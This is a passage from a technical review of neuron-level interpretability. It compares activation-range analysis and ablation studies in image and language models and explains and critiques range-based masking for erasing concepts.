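On all three datasets, BERT has the largest share of pairs with low overlap and Llama has the smallest. One possible reason is that BERT and GPT-2 were fine-tuned, which trains a model to separate the classes, while Llama was not. The models also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

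The token position probably matters too. The activations come from the token where the model is about to give its label, so in the last layers they have to differ between classes. A neuron that is high for sports articles might therefore represent the upcoming word "Sports" and have little to do with the article's content. This would also explain why the topics separate only in the later layers. Separate ranges are therefore easier to find in the penultimate layer, and the result may not carry over to concepts that the model isn't about to give as an answer.

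Pooling the datasets makes separation look better than it is within a task. When Haider and colleagues pool all of Llama's data, 43.4% of pairs overlap by less than a quarter, a larger share than in any of the three datasets alone. The increase probably comes from pairs that span two datasets, such as "love" from Emotions and "Village" from DBPedia-14. These inputs differ in length and style as well as concept, and a prompted model also receives different instructions and examples for each task.

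For selected Llama neurons, Haider and colleagues also took ten articles from the lower edge, the middle and the upper edge of a topic's activation range, and asked Gemini Pro to identify what each group had in common. For neuron 1525, the middle group was about technology, such as new processor chips. The upper group leaned towards business, with articles about subscription plans and a phone company's shares, and the lower group towards world news and sports.

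These labels are weak evidence of a gradual change in meaning. Gemini Pro received the class labels and the position of each group, so its labels weren't based on the texts alone. One of the lower-edge articles is about a single gene that turned mice into "marathon racers", and another is about an IBM supercomputer. Both are plainly science or technology stories, and their connection to sports or world news seems to come from a few words.

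### What happens below the highest activations

Most older methods for describing a neuron look only at the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether those inputs account for nearly all of a neuron's influence in ResNet-50, an image network. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each image in the ImageNet validation set. They wanted to find out which parts of a neuron's activation range matter and didn't try to erase a concept.

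They averaged the effects on accuracy and loss into one impact score per image, $I_k(x)$ for neuron $k$. After sorting the images from highest to lowest activation, they calculated what share of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th highest activation. If all images had the same impact, the top 10% would contribute 10% of the total.

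On average over all channels, the top 0.2% of images contributed 1.5% of the impact, the top 10% contributed 31% and the top half 77%. An image in the top 0.2% had over seven times the impact of an average image, but these images are so few that a description based on them leaves out nearly all of the neuron's effect. Impact was more concentrated in later layers, with the top 10% of images contributing 12% in the first convolutional layer and 39% in the last block.

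The measure may overstate the importance of low activations. It adds up absolute changes, so small effects that help one image and harm another don't cancel, and most images have ordinary activations. Still, a top-activation description can capture what a neuron does only if the neuron is close to inactive on most inputs, and these channels are not.

A neuron can respond to different content at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng describe a channel, neuron 136, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another, neuron 140, responds mostly to birds, but to different kinds at different levels. Neuron 136 is close to the ideal case for range-based masking, because blocking only its high activations might remove its response to snow while keeping its response to dogs.

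Oikarinen and Weng, however, describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts and don't conclude that each concept has its own range. They choose the weights so that the sum predicts the neuron's activation on every image. When they replaced a neuron's real activations with predicted ones, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods at preserving the network's output.

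If concepts' contributions add up like this, one activation value can have several causes. Suppose a clear view of snow contributes 4 and a dog contributes 2. An activation of 2 could come from a dog or from something that only half looks like snow, and a dog in the snow would produce 6. A range would reliably separate the two concepts only in images that clearly show just one of them. The single-label tasks in text studies come closer to this condition than photographs do.

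*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided the whole activation spectrum into ranges for image networks, two years before Haider and colleagues did so for language models. It built on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which described a neuron's highest activations with short logical formulas of labelled concepts. La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best formula for each range. Their main results come from the last layer of ResNet18, with scenes from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have marked the objects in each image.

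In the lowest range, 93% of 128 randomly chosen ResNet18 channels were unspecialised, compared with 37% in the second range, 1% in the third and none in the top two. The unspecialised channels' formulas consisted of colours and other very common labels, such as "black or blue or grey", and La Rosa and colleagues obtained the same kind of formula from untrained networks. ResNet18 applies ReLU, so its lowest activations are those closest to zero. They also studied a DenseNet161 layer without ReLU, whose activations can be negative. There, the unspecialised range was the middle one, again around zero, and both extremes were mostly specialised. The hidden-state coordinates of language models can also be negative, so they are more like the activations in the DenseNet161 layer.

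La Rosa and colleagues inspected the formulas by hand to see whether a channel's ranges had related meanings. One channel responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another went from windmills to closets to amusement parks. About 85% of channels had unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found unrelated concepts in 31% when considering only the highest activations. Part of the increase comes from the criterion, because five formulas offer more chances for a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgement is subjective and that the percentages are only indicative.

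Even the highest range matched concepts only loosely. On average, the best formula for that range covered 22% of its activations by area, and only 18% of the area that matched the formula had activations in the range. Masking the range would therefore affect much other content and miss most of the concept. These figures come from individual positions in an image, so they don't transfer directly to a classifier that gives one label per text, but they show that a range can have a recognisable theme without belonging to one concept.

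Work on the meanings of individual tokens gives less support for separate ranges. *Intra-neuronal attention within language models* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) found only a tenuous relationship between segments of a neuron's activation range and distinct categories of tokens, and only at very high activations. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) summarises similar findings that activation segments contain a mixture of meanings, which becomes more uniform as activation rises. At lower levels, the average activations of different categories barely differ.

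These results don't necessarily contradict the separation that Haider and colleagues observed in BERT, because token categories are much finer than AG-News topics and weren't labels the models were about to output. But the results do make it risky to assume that ranges found in a classification task reflect a general way in which neurons store concepts.

### Several themes among the highest activations

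If unrelated concepts activate a neuron at the same level, splitting its activations into ranges won't separate them. Three recent methods look for several themes within a neuron's strongest activations.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, recorded the activations of MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary web text. For each neuron, they sampled 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of activations, grouped them into five clusters by meaning and had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. They rated a neuron as more polysemantic when its five descriptions were less similar. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that an earlier study had labelled possibly monosemantic, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

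To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated new text from each one and calculated the probability that it activated the neuron more strongly than control text did. In GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 and the average was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. With descriptions taken at random from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65 and the average fell to 0.52. Choosing the best of five therefore raises the score even when the descriptions belong to other neurons, but the real descriptions did clearly better in this model.

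In Llama, the average real description scored 0.52, no better than chance. At least some of the five themes there may only reflect which excerpts happened to be grouped together. The method always produces five clusters, so it can measure how different they are but not how many concepts a neuron has. Kopf and colleagues found no consistent change in polysemanticity with depth across the models they tested.

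In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of themes vary. They collected text that strongly activates MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. One language-model agent proposed a broad explanation of each neuron, another split that explanation into single conditions, and a clustering step merged conditions with similar meanings. A final agent repeatedly revised each explanation so that it better predicted the neuron's activations.

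Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 themes per neuron in the Llama layers they tested and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models, with no steady increase or decrease from early to late layers. The counts may depend on the procedure as well as the neuron, because they designed the first agent to retain every plausible explanation. After revision, the explanations scored 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 in the other models on a correlation measure of how well they predicted activations. The themes therefore capture real patterns but leave much of each neuron's activity unexplained.

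Both methods cluster text or explanations, but neither tests whether the resulting themes have different activation levels. The top 1% can span a wide range of values, so one theme could still have consistently higher activations than another within it. If the themes are mixed at every level, however, masking the upper range would affect them all.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores how clearly the strongest activations of a channel in an image network fall into groups. Gupta and Kumar took the 50 Tiny-ImageNet patches that most activated each channel in the last two blocks of ResNet-50. Their index multiplies three scores, which measure how distinct the clusters are, how well they match the image classes, and how clearly an image-and-text model can name them. The median index in the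 last block was above the 75th percentile of the block before it.

They also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch that activated each channel most. A patch from the same cluster increased the activation, while one from the channel's other cluster reduced it. This is evidence that the clusters differ, but it is also puzzling, because patches in both clusters were among the 50 that activated the channel most. The effect of a patch may depend on how well it fits the surrounding image.

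There are reasons to give the index itself little weight. Each of its three scores is supposed to be high only if it exceeds a random baseline, but the baseline for the cluster score comes from rotating all the patches' vectors together. This leaves every distance between them unchanged, so it should produce nearly the same clusters as the original data. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless report that the cluster score separates real channels from the baseline perfectly in the last block. For the full index in that block, they report an AUROC of 0.599 in the text but 0.987 in the table. The ranking of channels is also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.42 between rankings based on 40 and 50 patches. Gupta and Kumar add that their method may miss polysemanticity at moderate activations, which matter most if concepts occupy different ranges.

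## Experiments that switch off whole neurons

Recorded activations can show that a neuron responds to several classes, but not that the model's answers depend on it. Masking experiments test that dependence directly. Many early experiments masked single channels in image classifiers and led to a dispute over whether neurons that respond to one class matter more than neurons that respond to many.

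### Single channels in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was with the index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose on the whole test set.

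Masking selective units did no more damage than masking others. In a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from masking it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so masking a selective channel tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, masking selective channels did no more damage than masking unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explanations of a network based on its most selective units may be misleading.

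They also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training. With batch normalisation, single channels were less selective but carried more information about the classes, and the networks lost less accuracy as more channels were masked at random. Networks that share neurons between classes can therefore be more resistant to masking, at least when the masked neurons are chosen at random.

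Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but recorded the loss of accuracy separately for each class. Their networks included an AlexNet trained on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One channel in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half the channels in the layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal changed overall accuracy by a full point.

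The two studies are compatible. With 365 equally common classes, losing one of them completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, so removing a neuron that serves a single class barely changes the overall figure. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of the overall loss, but found that it predicts the largest loss in any one class well. Averaging across classes explains less of the result on CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes could lower overall accuracy by up to ten points.

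The largest accuracy loss in any class is a noisy measure, because some class will do badly by chance. Suppose a mask turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, at random. With the 200 test images per class in Places, the worst of the 365 classes would typically lose about 4 points. With ImageNet's 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, the worst would lose about 9 points. The losses of 15 to 50 points on Places are much larger than this, but a 10-point loss in one ImageNet class would be weak evidence that the mask harmed that class.

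Removing the bed channel to erase the bedroom class would also damage the youth hostel class, even though the channel is not polysemantic.

### Groups of channels chosen for one class

Zhou and colleagues also removed channels in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Averaged over all classes, removing five channels lowered accuracy on the targeted class by 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference, so the damage depends on which channels are removed.

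*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives a more detailed example from a scene classifier with 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. Removing the four most important channels for ski resorts lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

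Some of that small overall drop is interference. If the classifier's 365 scene classes are equally common, ski resorts can account for at most 0.27 of the 0.7 points lost. The other classes account for at least 0.43 points, which is as much as losing 15 points in each of ten classes. The overall figure doesn't show whether the loss was concentrated in similar scenes, such as other snowy landscapes, or spread across all the other classes.

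In the reverse experiment, removing the 492 least important channels for a class, and keeping only 20, reduced accuracy on that class by 3.6 points on average. When the network kept only the ski-resort channels, its accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%. A small group of channels can thus be nearly sufficient for one class while being almost useless for the rest.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none. The effect of a mask can depend on whether it covers one unit or many. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues (2018) agreed with Morcos and colleagues when they masked single units, but found selectivity beneficial when they masked units cumulatively. Redundancy between units could explain the difference.

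All these experiments mask units in a network that learned its task with every unit present. They can show what the finished network depends on, but not whether it needed selective units to learn the task. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos studied that question by training networks with a penalty on class selectivity instead of masking them afterwards. Someone who wants to edit an existing model, however, needs to know what the finished network depends on.

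### How the ranking changes the result in language models

Studies of language models usually mask many neurons together, which makes the choice of how to rank neurons more important. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) ranked them by probe weights. Dai and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons", MLP units tied to individual facts. This method raises a neuron from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up how much each step changes the probability of the correct answer.

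If no other neuron changes, the total is the probability with the neuron intact minus the probability with the neuron at zero. A high score means that zeroing the neuron makes this answer less likely, but it doesn't measure the effect on other answers that depend on the neuron. Haider and colleagues make a similar criticism of gradient-based methods, which they say can't separate concepts that overlap within a neuron.

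For the Emotions dataset, they compared three other rankings. The table shows how much accuracy fell on the target emotion and, on average, on the other five.

| Model | Ranking | Loss on target | Loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Mean absolute activation | 0.735 | 0.103 |
| GPT-2 | Difference of means | 0.524 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 | Probe weights | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| Llama | Mean absolute activation | 0.805 | 0.511 |
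| Llama | Difference of means | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| Llama | Probe weights | 0.177 | 0.169 |

In GPT-2, masking the neurons with the largest activations nearly erased the target emotion and lowered the other emotions' scores by about ten points. Masking the neurons with the largest probe weights had almost no effect. This fits Antverg and Belinkov's warning that a probe can rely on information that the model doesn't use, but there are two other possible explanations.

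Ranking neurons by probe weight can favour those whose activations are already close to zero, because a probe needs a large weight to make use of small activations. Setting these neurons to zero changes little. Also, if several neurons carry the same information, a probe trained to keep its weights sparse may give weight to only one of them, so the mask removes that neuron and leaves its duplicates. Duplicates seem to be common. A 2020 study by Dalvi and colleagues classed about 85% of neurons in BERT and XLNet, another transformer, as redundant.

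In Llama, masking neurons ranked by difference of means reduced accuracy by 0.751 on both the target emotion and the others, which is suspiciously even. The formula produces one ranking for the whole task, so it would select the same neurons whichever emotion is the target. Averaged over all six targets, the two losses would then have to be equal, provided that each emotion counts equally. In that case, the result would not show whether a class-specific difference of means is selective. In GPT-2, the same method reduced accuracy six times as much on the target as on the others. A single ranking could hardly produce that difference, so the two models may have been tested with different versions of the method.

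The two GPT-2 figures for mean absolute activation may also come from a larger mask than the other rankings' figures. Haider and colleagues describe every mask in this comparison as covering 30% of neurons, but these two figures are identical to those from their main experiment, where the mask covers 50%. If they used the larger mask here, part of this ranking's advantage comes from removing more neurons. For Llama, both experiments supposedly mask 30%, yet the loss on the other emotions is 0.511 in one and 0.696 in the other. Such a wide gap between two runs of the same method makes moderate differences between rankings hard to interpret.

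### Masking one sense of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested the distinction between two meanings of the same word, which is much finer than a distinction between topics or emotions. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both the financial and the riverside sense may only detect the word, though it might seem to combine two unrelated concepts.

They took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have labelled the sense of each word, and recorded the activations of the MLP units at the ambiguous word. For each unit, they calculated the separation $d$ between its activations for the two senses. Units with $d$ above 2 counted as sense-selective, and relatively active units with $d$ below 0.5 counted as sense-blind. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's units were sense-selective.

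For 53 words, they then replaced the activations of selected units with their average values, in all layers at once. Each group contained 142 units. The table shows how much perplexity changed on sentences with each sense of the word. Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes.

| Masked units in GPT-2 | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
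| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that masking sense-selective units was 6.6 times as specific as masking sense-blind ones. This corresponds to the average specificity for sense A (0.66) and sense B (2.52), divided by the 0.24 for sense-blind units. Sense B accounts for most of the 6.6, and the ratio for sense A alone is under 3. The random group is the fairer comparison, because its specificity of 0.32 shows how far the two changes can differ when units are not selected for either sense. Compared with that group, the average ratio is about 5, and the ratio for sense A is only about 2.

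The effects are also small. On a separate test of whether GPT-2 favours words that fit the correct sense, accuracy was 73% before masking. Masking sense-selective units lowered it by 8 points, and masking sense-blind units lowered it by less than one point. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, masking sense-selective units changed the output distribution only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as masking the other groups, compared with 3 to 5 times in the smallest models.

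Some of the sense-selective units may have qualified by chance, because SemCor provides only 5 to 15 sentences per sense for these words. With five sentences per sense, about 1.3% of units with normally distributed activations would exceed a $d$ of 2 even if they didn't distinguish the senses. With ten, about 0.03% would. Chance selections would weaken the effect on new sentences but could exaggerate it on the sentences used to select the units.

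Masking the units for either sense of a word clearly raised perplexity on that sense but barely raised it on the other, as a selective mask should. The experiment doesn't show whether the same mask would spare other words, so it measures interference between two concepts, not across a large set.

### When masking raises accuracy

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, had trouble lowering accuracy by masking neurons. They looked for MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to one of six emotions or four rhetorical devices. Setting the selected units to zero raised accuracy in eight of the ten categories, by as much as 10.67 points for humour, and lowered it only for surprise and sarcasm.

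Zheng and colleagues suspect that other neurons compensated for the missing ones. Counterweights of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe could also explain an improvement. A simpler possibility is that the method selected the wrong neurons. It ranks units by the entropy of their activation frequencies,

$$H_u = -\sum_e P_{u,e} \log P_{u,e}$$

where $P_{u,e}$ is the share of tokens in category $e$ that activate unit $u$. Low entropy is supposed to indicate a selective unit. However, the published formula doesn't rescale the frequencies so that they add up to 1 across categories. A unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens for all six emotions would have an entropy of 0.04, while one that fires on 60% of tokens for happiness and 1% for the others would have 0.54. The first unit, which is nearly always silent and has no preference, would rank as more selective. If Zheng and colleagues used the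 formula as written, it is unsurprising that masking the selected units didn't reduce accuracy.

Their solution was an attenuated mask. It ranks units by the difference between their average activations on target and non-target sentences, then scales the chosen activations down instead of removing them:

$$n'_u = n_u\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{A_u}{A_u^{max}}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $A_u$ is the unit's activation level. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, the procedure makes the selection threshold stricter and increases $\alpha$. Test accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points in all ten categories, and by similar amounts on five other datasets.

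These losses are weak evidence that the neurons are specific to their categories, because the procedure strengthens the mask until it does damage, and a strong enough mask on almost any large set of neurons would do the same. The procedure also changes which neurons are selected along with the type of mask, so the comparison with zeroing doesn't isolate the benefit of attenuation. The published comparison doesn't include random neurons tuned the same way, or accuracy on non-target categories, which is needed to measure interference.

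### Removing the neurons for a task

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied whole skills, using versions of the Qwen2.5 language model that specialise in mathematics or programming, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each MLP unit, they took the difference between its average activation size on the target task and its average on question answering and everyday dialogue, then divided this by the unit's standard deviation. They then deleted units from the weight matrices, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as fixing those units' activations at zero.

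Deleting the 10% of units most selective for the target task reduced accuracy on that task to nearly zero. The models produced incoherent text or repeated themselves endlessly. On question answering and dialogue, their outputs remained fairly similar to those of the unpruned models.

Deleting units from the other end of the ranking had the opposite effect. It harmed question answering and dialogue more than any other kind of pruning, and harmed the target task less than random pruning. Together, the two results are stronger evidence of specialisation than either alone, because deleting units that were more important for everything would have done more damage on both kinds of task.

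Deleting units still caused considerable interference. When Siam and colleagues deleted the 10% of units least selective for the target task, the larger mathematics model fell only from 94.5% to 92.2%, but the smaller programming model fell from 62.8% to 45.1%, although the deleted units were supposed to matter least to the task. One reason is that the ranking uses relative activation, so a unit that is very active on programming but slightly more active on dialogue gets a negative score, even if both tasks depend on it.

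The evidence that other tasks survived is also less precise than an accuracy score. Siam and colleagues measured how similar the pruned model's text was to the original's, and a fluent answer with the wrong name can still score well. They also deliberately excluded mathematics from the comparison for the programming models, and programming from that for the mathematics models, because the two skills probably share underlying structure. Interference is most likely on those tasks, so the experiment may understate it.

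### Damage from the replacement value

In all these experiments, some of the damage may come from the unusual replacement value rather than from the missing information. Even an ordinary value can be unusual in combination with the other activations.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean is a common remedy, but it isn't always less damaging than zeroing. Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing channels with their means did significantly more damage than zeroing them. These networks used ReLU, so many activations were probably already zero. Suppose a unit is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Zeroing leaves the unit's activation unchanged on 90% of inputs, while mean replacement changes it on all of them.

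Llama's hidden state has no such natural zero, yet replacing activations with their means did more damage than zeroing them there too. When Haider and colleagues masked whole neurons for DBPedia-14 classes, mean replacement raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 points, zeroing by about 5.2, and halving the activations by 2.9 to 3.7. Each mean is an ordinary value for its own neuron, but hundreds of means together may form a combination that no real text produces. Zheng and colleagues' mean substitution has a further problem, because they used the average of all the other units in the layer instead of the unit's own average.

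Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input chosen at random. Each value is realistic, but it can support the wrong answer. The unit that is usually 0 would be set to 10 on a tenth of inputs, as if its concept were present. If a mask covers many neurons and takes all their values from the same input, it can insert a coherent false concept. Taking each value from a different input avoids this, but produces unrealistic combinations of values.

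Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, looks for the constant that does the least damage:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x;\ h_j = c)\big]$$

where $L$ is the model's loss when neuron $j$ has the fixed value $c$ on every input. Any constant removes all the information that the neuron carries about the input. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can have a lower average loss than $c^*$ on the same data. The loss that remains at $c^*$ comes from the missing information, and any additional loss comes from the choice of value.

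In the earlier example with two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and classes A, B and C, setting $h_1$ to zero causes errors on A and B, while setting it to any constant between 1 and 4 causes an error only on C. No constant avoids every error, because B and C differ only in $h_1$. One of the two errors from zeroing $h_1$ is therefore due to the missing information, and the other is due to the choice of zero.

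In this example, the model still classifies A correctly when the best constant replaces $h_1$, because $h_2$ alone is enough to recognise A. Someone who zeroed $h_1$ and saw the model stop predicting A would wrongly conclude that the neuron is necessary to tell A from the other classes. Optimal ablation is better suited to measuring what a neuron contributes than to erasing a concept, because the constant that minimises the overall loss may well preserve the target concept.

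### What random neurons can and can't control for

Zhou and colleagues, Ait Hou and Hwa, and Siam and colleagues all masked random neurons as a control for the size of the mask, and Siam and colleagues used two random selections. Haider and colleagues didn't include this control in their comparison of rankings, so their results can't show how much of Llama's large loss on the other emotions would follow from masking any 30% of its neurons.

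Even a random control may not be a fair match for a mask that selects neurons with large activations. Llama's version of layer normalisation divides every value in the hidden state by the vector's root-mean-square size. If the values in a hidden state are normally distributed around zero, the 30% with the largest magnitudes hold about 78% of the vector's squared length. Zeroing them makes the remaining values about 2.1 times as large as normal after rescaling, compared with only 1.2 times for zeroing a random 30%.

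Real masks would fall between these figures, because their neurons are ranked by class averages rather than by their values on each input. Still, a mask of highly active neurons also disturbs the unmasked neurons more than a random mask of equal size does. Some of the harm to other classes could come from this disturbance, even if those classes don't use the masked neurons.

The problem also affects masks based on differences between tasks. Siam and colleagues deleted the units most selective for mathematics, meaning those more active on mathematics problems than on dialogue. Deleting them therefore tends to change the network's hidden state more on mathematics, whether or not the units contain mathematical knowledge. Random units don't have this bias. A stricter control would choose random neurons with similar activation levels on the target task, or weaken the selective mask until it changes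 the hidden state as much as the random mask does.

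## How range-based masking works

Range-based masking selects the same neurons as whole-neuron masking but changes each one only when its activation is in its usual range for the target class. Haider and colleagues call their version NeuronLens.

### The procedure

The first steps are the usual ones: store the hidden states of labelled training items, rank the neurons for the target class and select the top share. For each selected neuron $j$, NeuronLens then calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its activations on the target-class items. With a chosen width $\tau$, it attributes the following range to the target class:

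$$AR_j = [\mu_j - \tau\sigma_j,\ \mu_j + \tau\sigma_j]$$

When the model later processes a new input, a gate checks the current value of each selected neuron:

$$h_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi(h_j) & \text{if } h_j \in AR_j \\ h_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\phi$ sets the replacement. For erasure, Haider and colleagues mainly use $\phi(h_j) = 0$, but the same gate works with scaling, mean replacement or any other change to the activation. The gate doesn't need the input's label, and the method requires no training beyond estimating two numbers per neuron.

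Suppose a neuron's activations on sports articles have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\tau = 2.5$, its range runs from 1 to 11. Masking sets an activation of 9 to zero and leaves an activation of 12 unchanged, whatever the article is about. If business articles average 10 on this neuron, most of their activations fall in the range too.

The other classes' stored activations do not affect where the range lies. They can affect only the ranking, and Haider and colleagues mostly rank neurons by mean absolute activation, which does not use them. The procedure therefore never checks whether another class's activations fall in the same range. If a selected neuron stays close to 6 on every article, it gets a narrow range around 6, and the gate zeroes it on nearly every article, just as whole-neuron masking does.

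### Choosing the width

Haider and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.5, which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. As $\tau$ grows, the range eventually includes every value the neuron takes, and the method becomes whole-neuron masking.

For GPT-2 on AG-News, accuracy on the target class fell from 0.90 at $\tau = 0.3$ to 0.61 at $\tau = 2.4$, then barely changed, reaching 0.60 at $\tau = 4.5$. Normally distributed activations would produce this plateau, because a range of 2.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean already covers 98% of the target's values. Widening the range further mostly adds activations from other classes. Mean auxiliary accuracy fell by 1.4 points between $\tau = 0.3$ and $\tau = 2.4$, and by another 5.2 points between $\tau = 2.4$ and $\tau = 4.5$.

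These accuracy figures support a $\tau$ near 2.5, but confidence on the auxiliary classes fell earlier. It dropped from 0.936 to 0.885 between $\tau = 0.3$ and $\tau = 2.4$, and then by only another 0.027. The mask was already lowering the model's confidence in its correct answers on other topics, though seldom enough to change them.

### When other classes escape the range

How often the gate catches another class depends on the separation $d$ between the two classes. If both classes have normal distributions with equal spread, the share of the other class's activations that falls in the target's range is

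$$P(d) = \Phi(\tau - d) - \Phi(-\tau - d),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The table gives illustrative values calculated from this formula, not measurements. The last column assumes a mask of 384 neurons, half of BERT's hidden state, with the same separation on every neuron.

| Class of the input | In range at $\tau = 1$ | In range at $\tau = 2.5$ | Average number masked at $\tau = 2.5$ |
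|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 68% | 98.8% | 379 |
| Other, $d = 0.5$ | 62% | 98% | 375 |
| Other, $d = 1$ | 48% | 93% | 358 |
| Other, $d = 2$ | 16% | 69% | 266 |
| Other, $d = 3$ | 2% | 31% | 118 |
| Other, $d = 4$ | 0.1% | 7% | 26 |

With $\tau = 2.5$, the gate masks all but about five of the 384 selected neurons on a target input, so it should erase the target almost as thoroughly as whole-neuron masking does. Any advantage has to come from the neurons it leaves unmasked on other inputs, and there are few of these unless the classes are far apart. At $d = 1$, it leaves only 26 unmasked.

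For half of another class's activations to fall outside the range, $d$ must equal $\tau$, which puts that class's mean 2.5 standard deviations away at the standard setting. This is a stricter requirement than low overlap in the recorded activations. Under the same assumptions, an overlap of 25% corresponds to a separation of about 1.6 standard deviations, and at that distance the range still contains 82% of the other class's activations.

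A narrower range changes fewer activations from other classes, but also fewer from the target class. With $\tau = 1$, the gate leaves about a third of the selected neurons unchanged on target inputs. Whether masking the rest is enough to erase the class depends on how much redundant information the unchanged neurons carry. Haider and colleagues use $\tau = 1$ in one experiment, where they apply ranges to the whole hidden state instead of a selected share of neurons.

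The best width depends on the separation. At $d = 1$, the share of target activations caught exceeds the share of the other class caught by 21 percentage points with $\tau = 1$, but by only 6 with $\tau = 2.5$. At $d = 4$, the wider range does better, and the differences are 68 and 92 points. A single $\tau$ for all neurons is therefore a compromise. A procedure that also took the other classes into account could choose a different width for each neuron.

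These figures change when the classes have unequal spreads. If another class has the same mean as the target but twice the standard deviation, the range with $\tau = 2.5$ catches 79% of its activations and spares the rest, even though $\mu_j$ alone couldn't distinguish the two classes. A class with a smaller spread than the target is harder to spare because more of its activations can fall inside the range.

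With many classes, it is also hard to find one neuron whose activations fall in a separate range for each class. If 14 class means were spaced four standard deviations apart, the lowest and highest would be 52 standard deviations apart. Range-based masking doesn't require such a neuron, however, because different neurons can separate the target from different classes. The harm to each auxiliary class then depends on how many of the selected neurons separate it from the target.

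### Adaptive dampening

A fixed replacement treats every activation in the range alike, although one near the centre is usually better evidence of the target class than one near the edge. Haider and colleagues therefore propose adaptive dampening, which multiplies the activation by a factor that grows with its distance from the target mean:

$$a(x) = \beta\,\frac{|x-\mu_j|}{2.5\,\sigma_j}, \qquad \phi(x) = a(x)\,x$$

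Every neuron uses $\beta = 0.5$. The factor that scales the activation is zero at the centre of the range and 0.5 at either edge. Activations outside the range stay unchanged.

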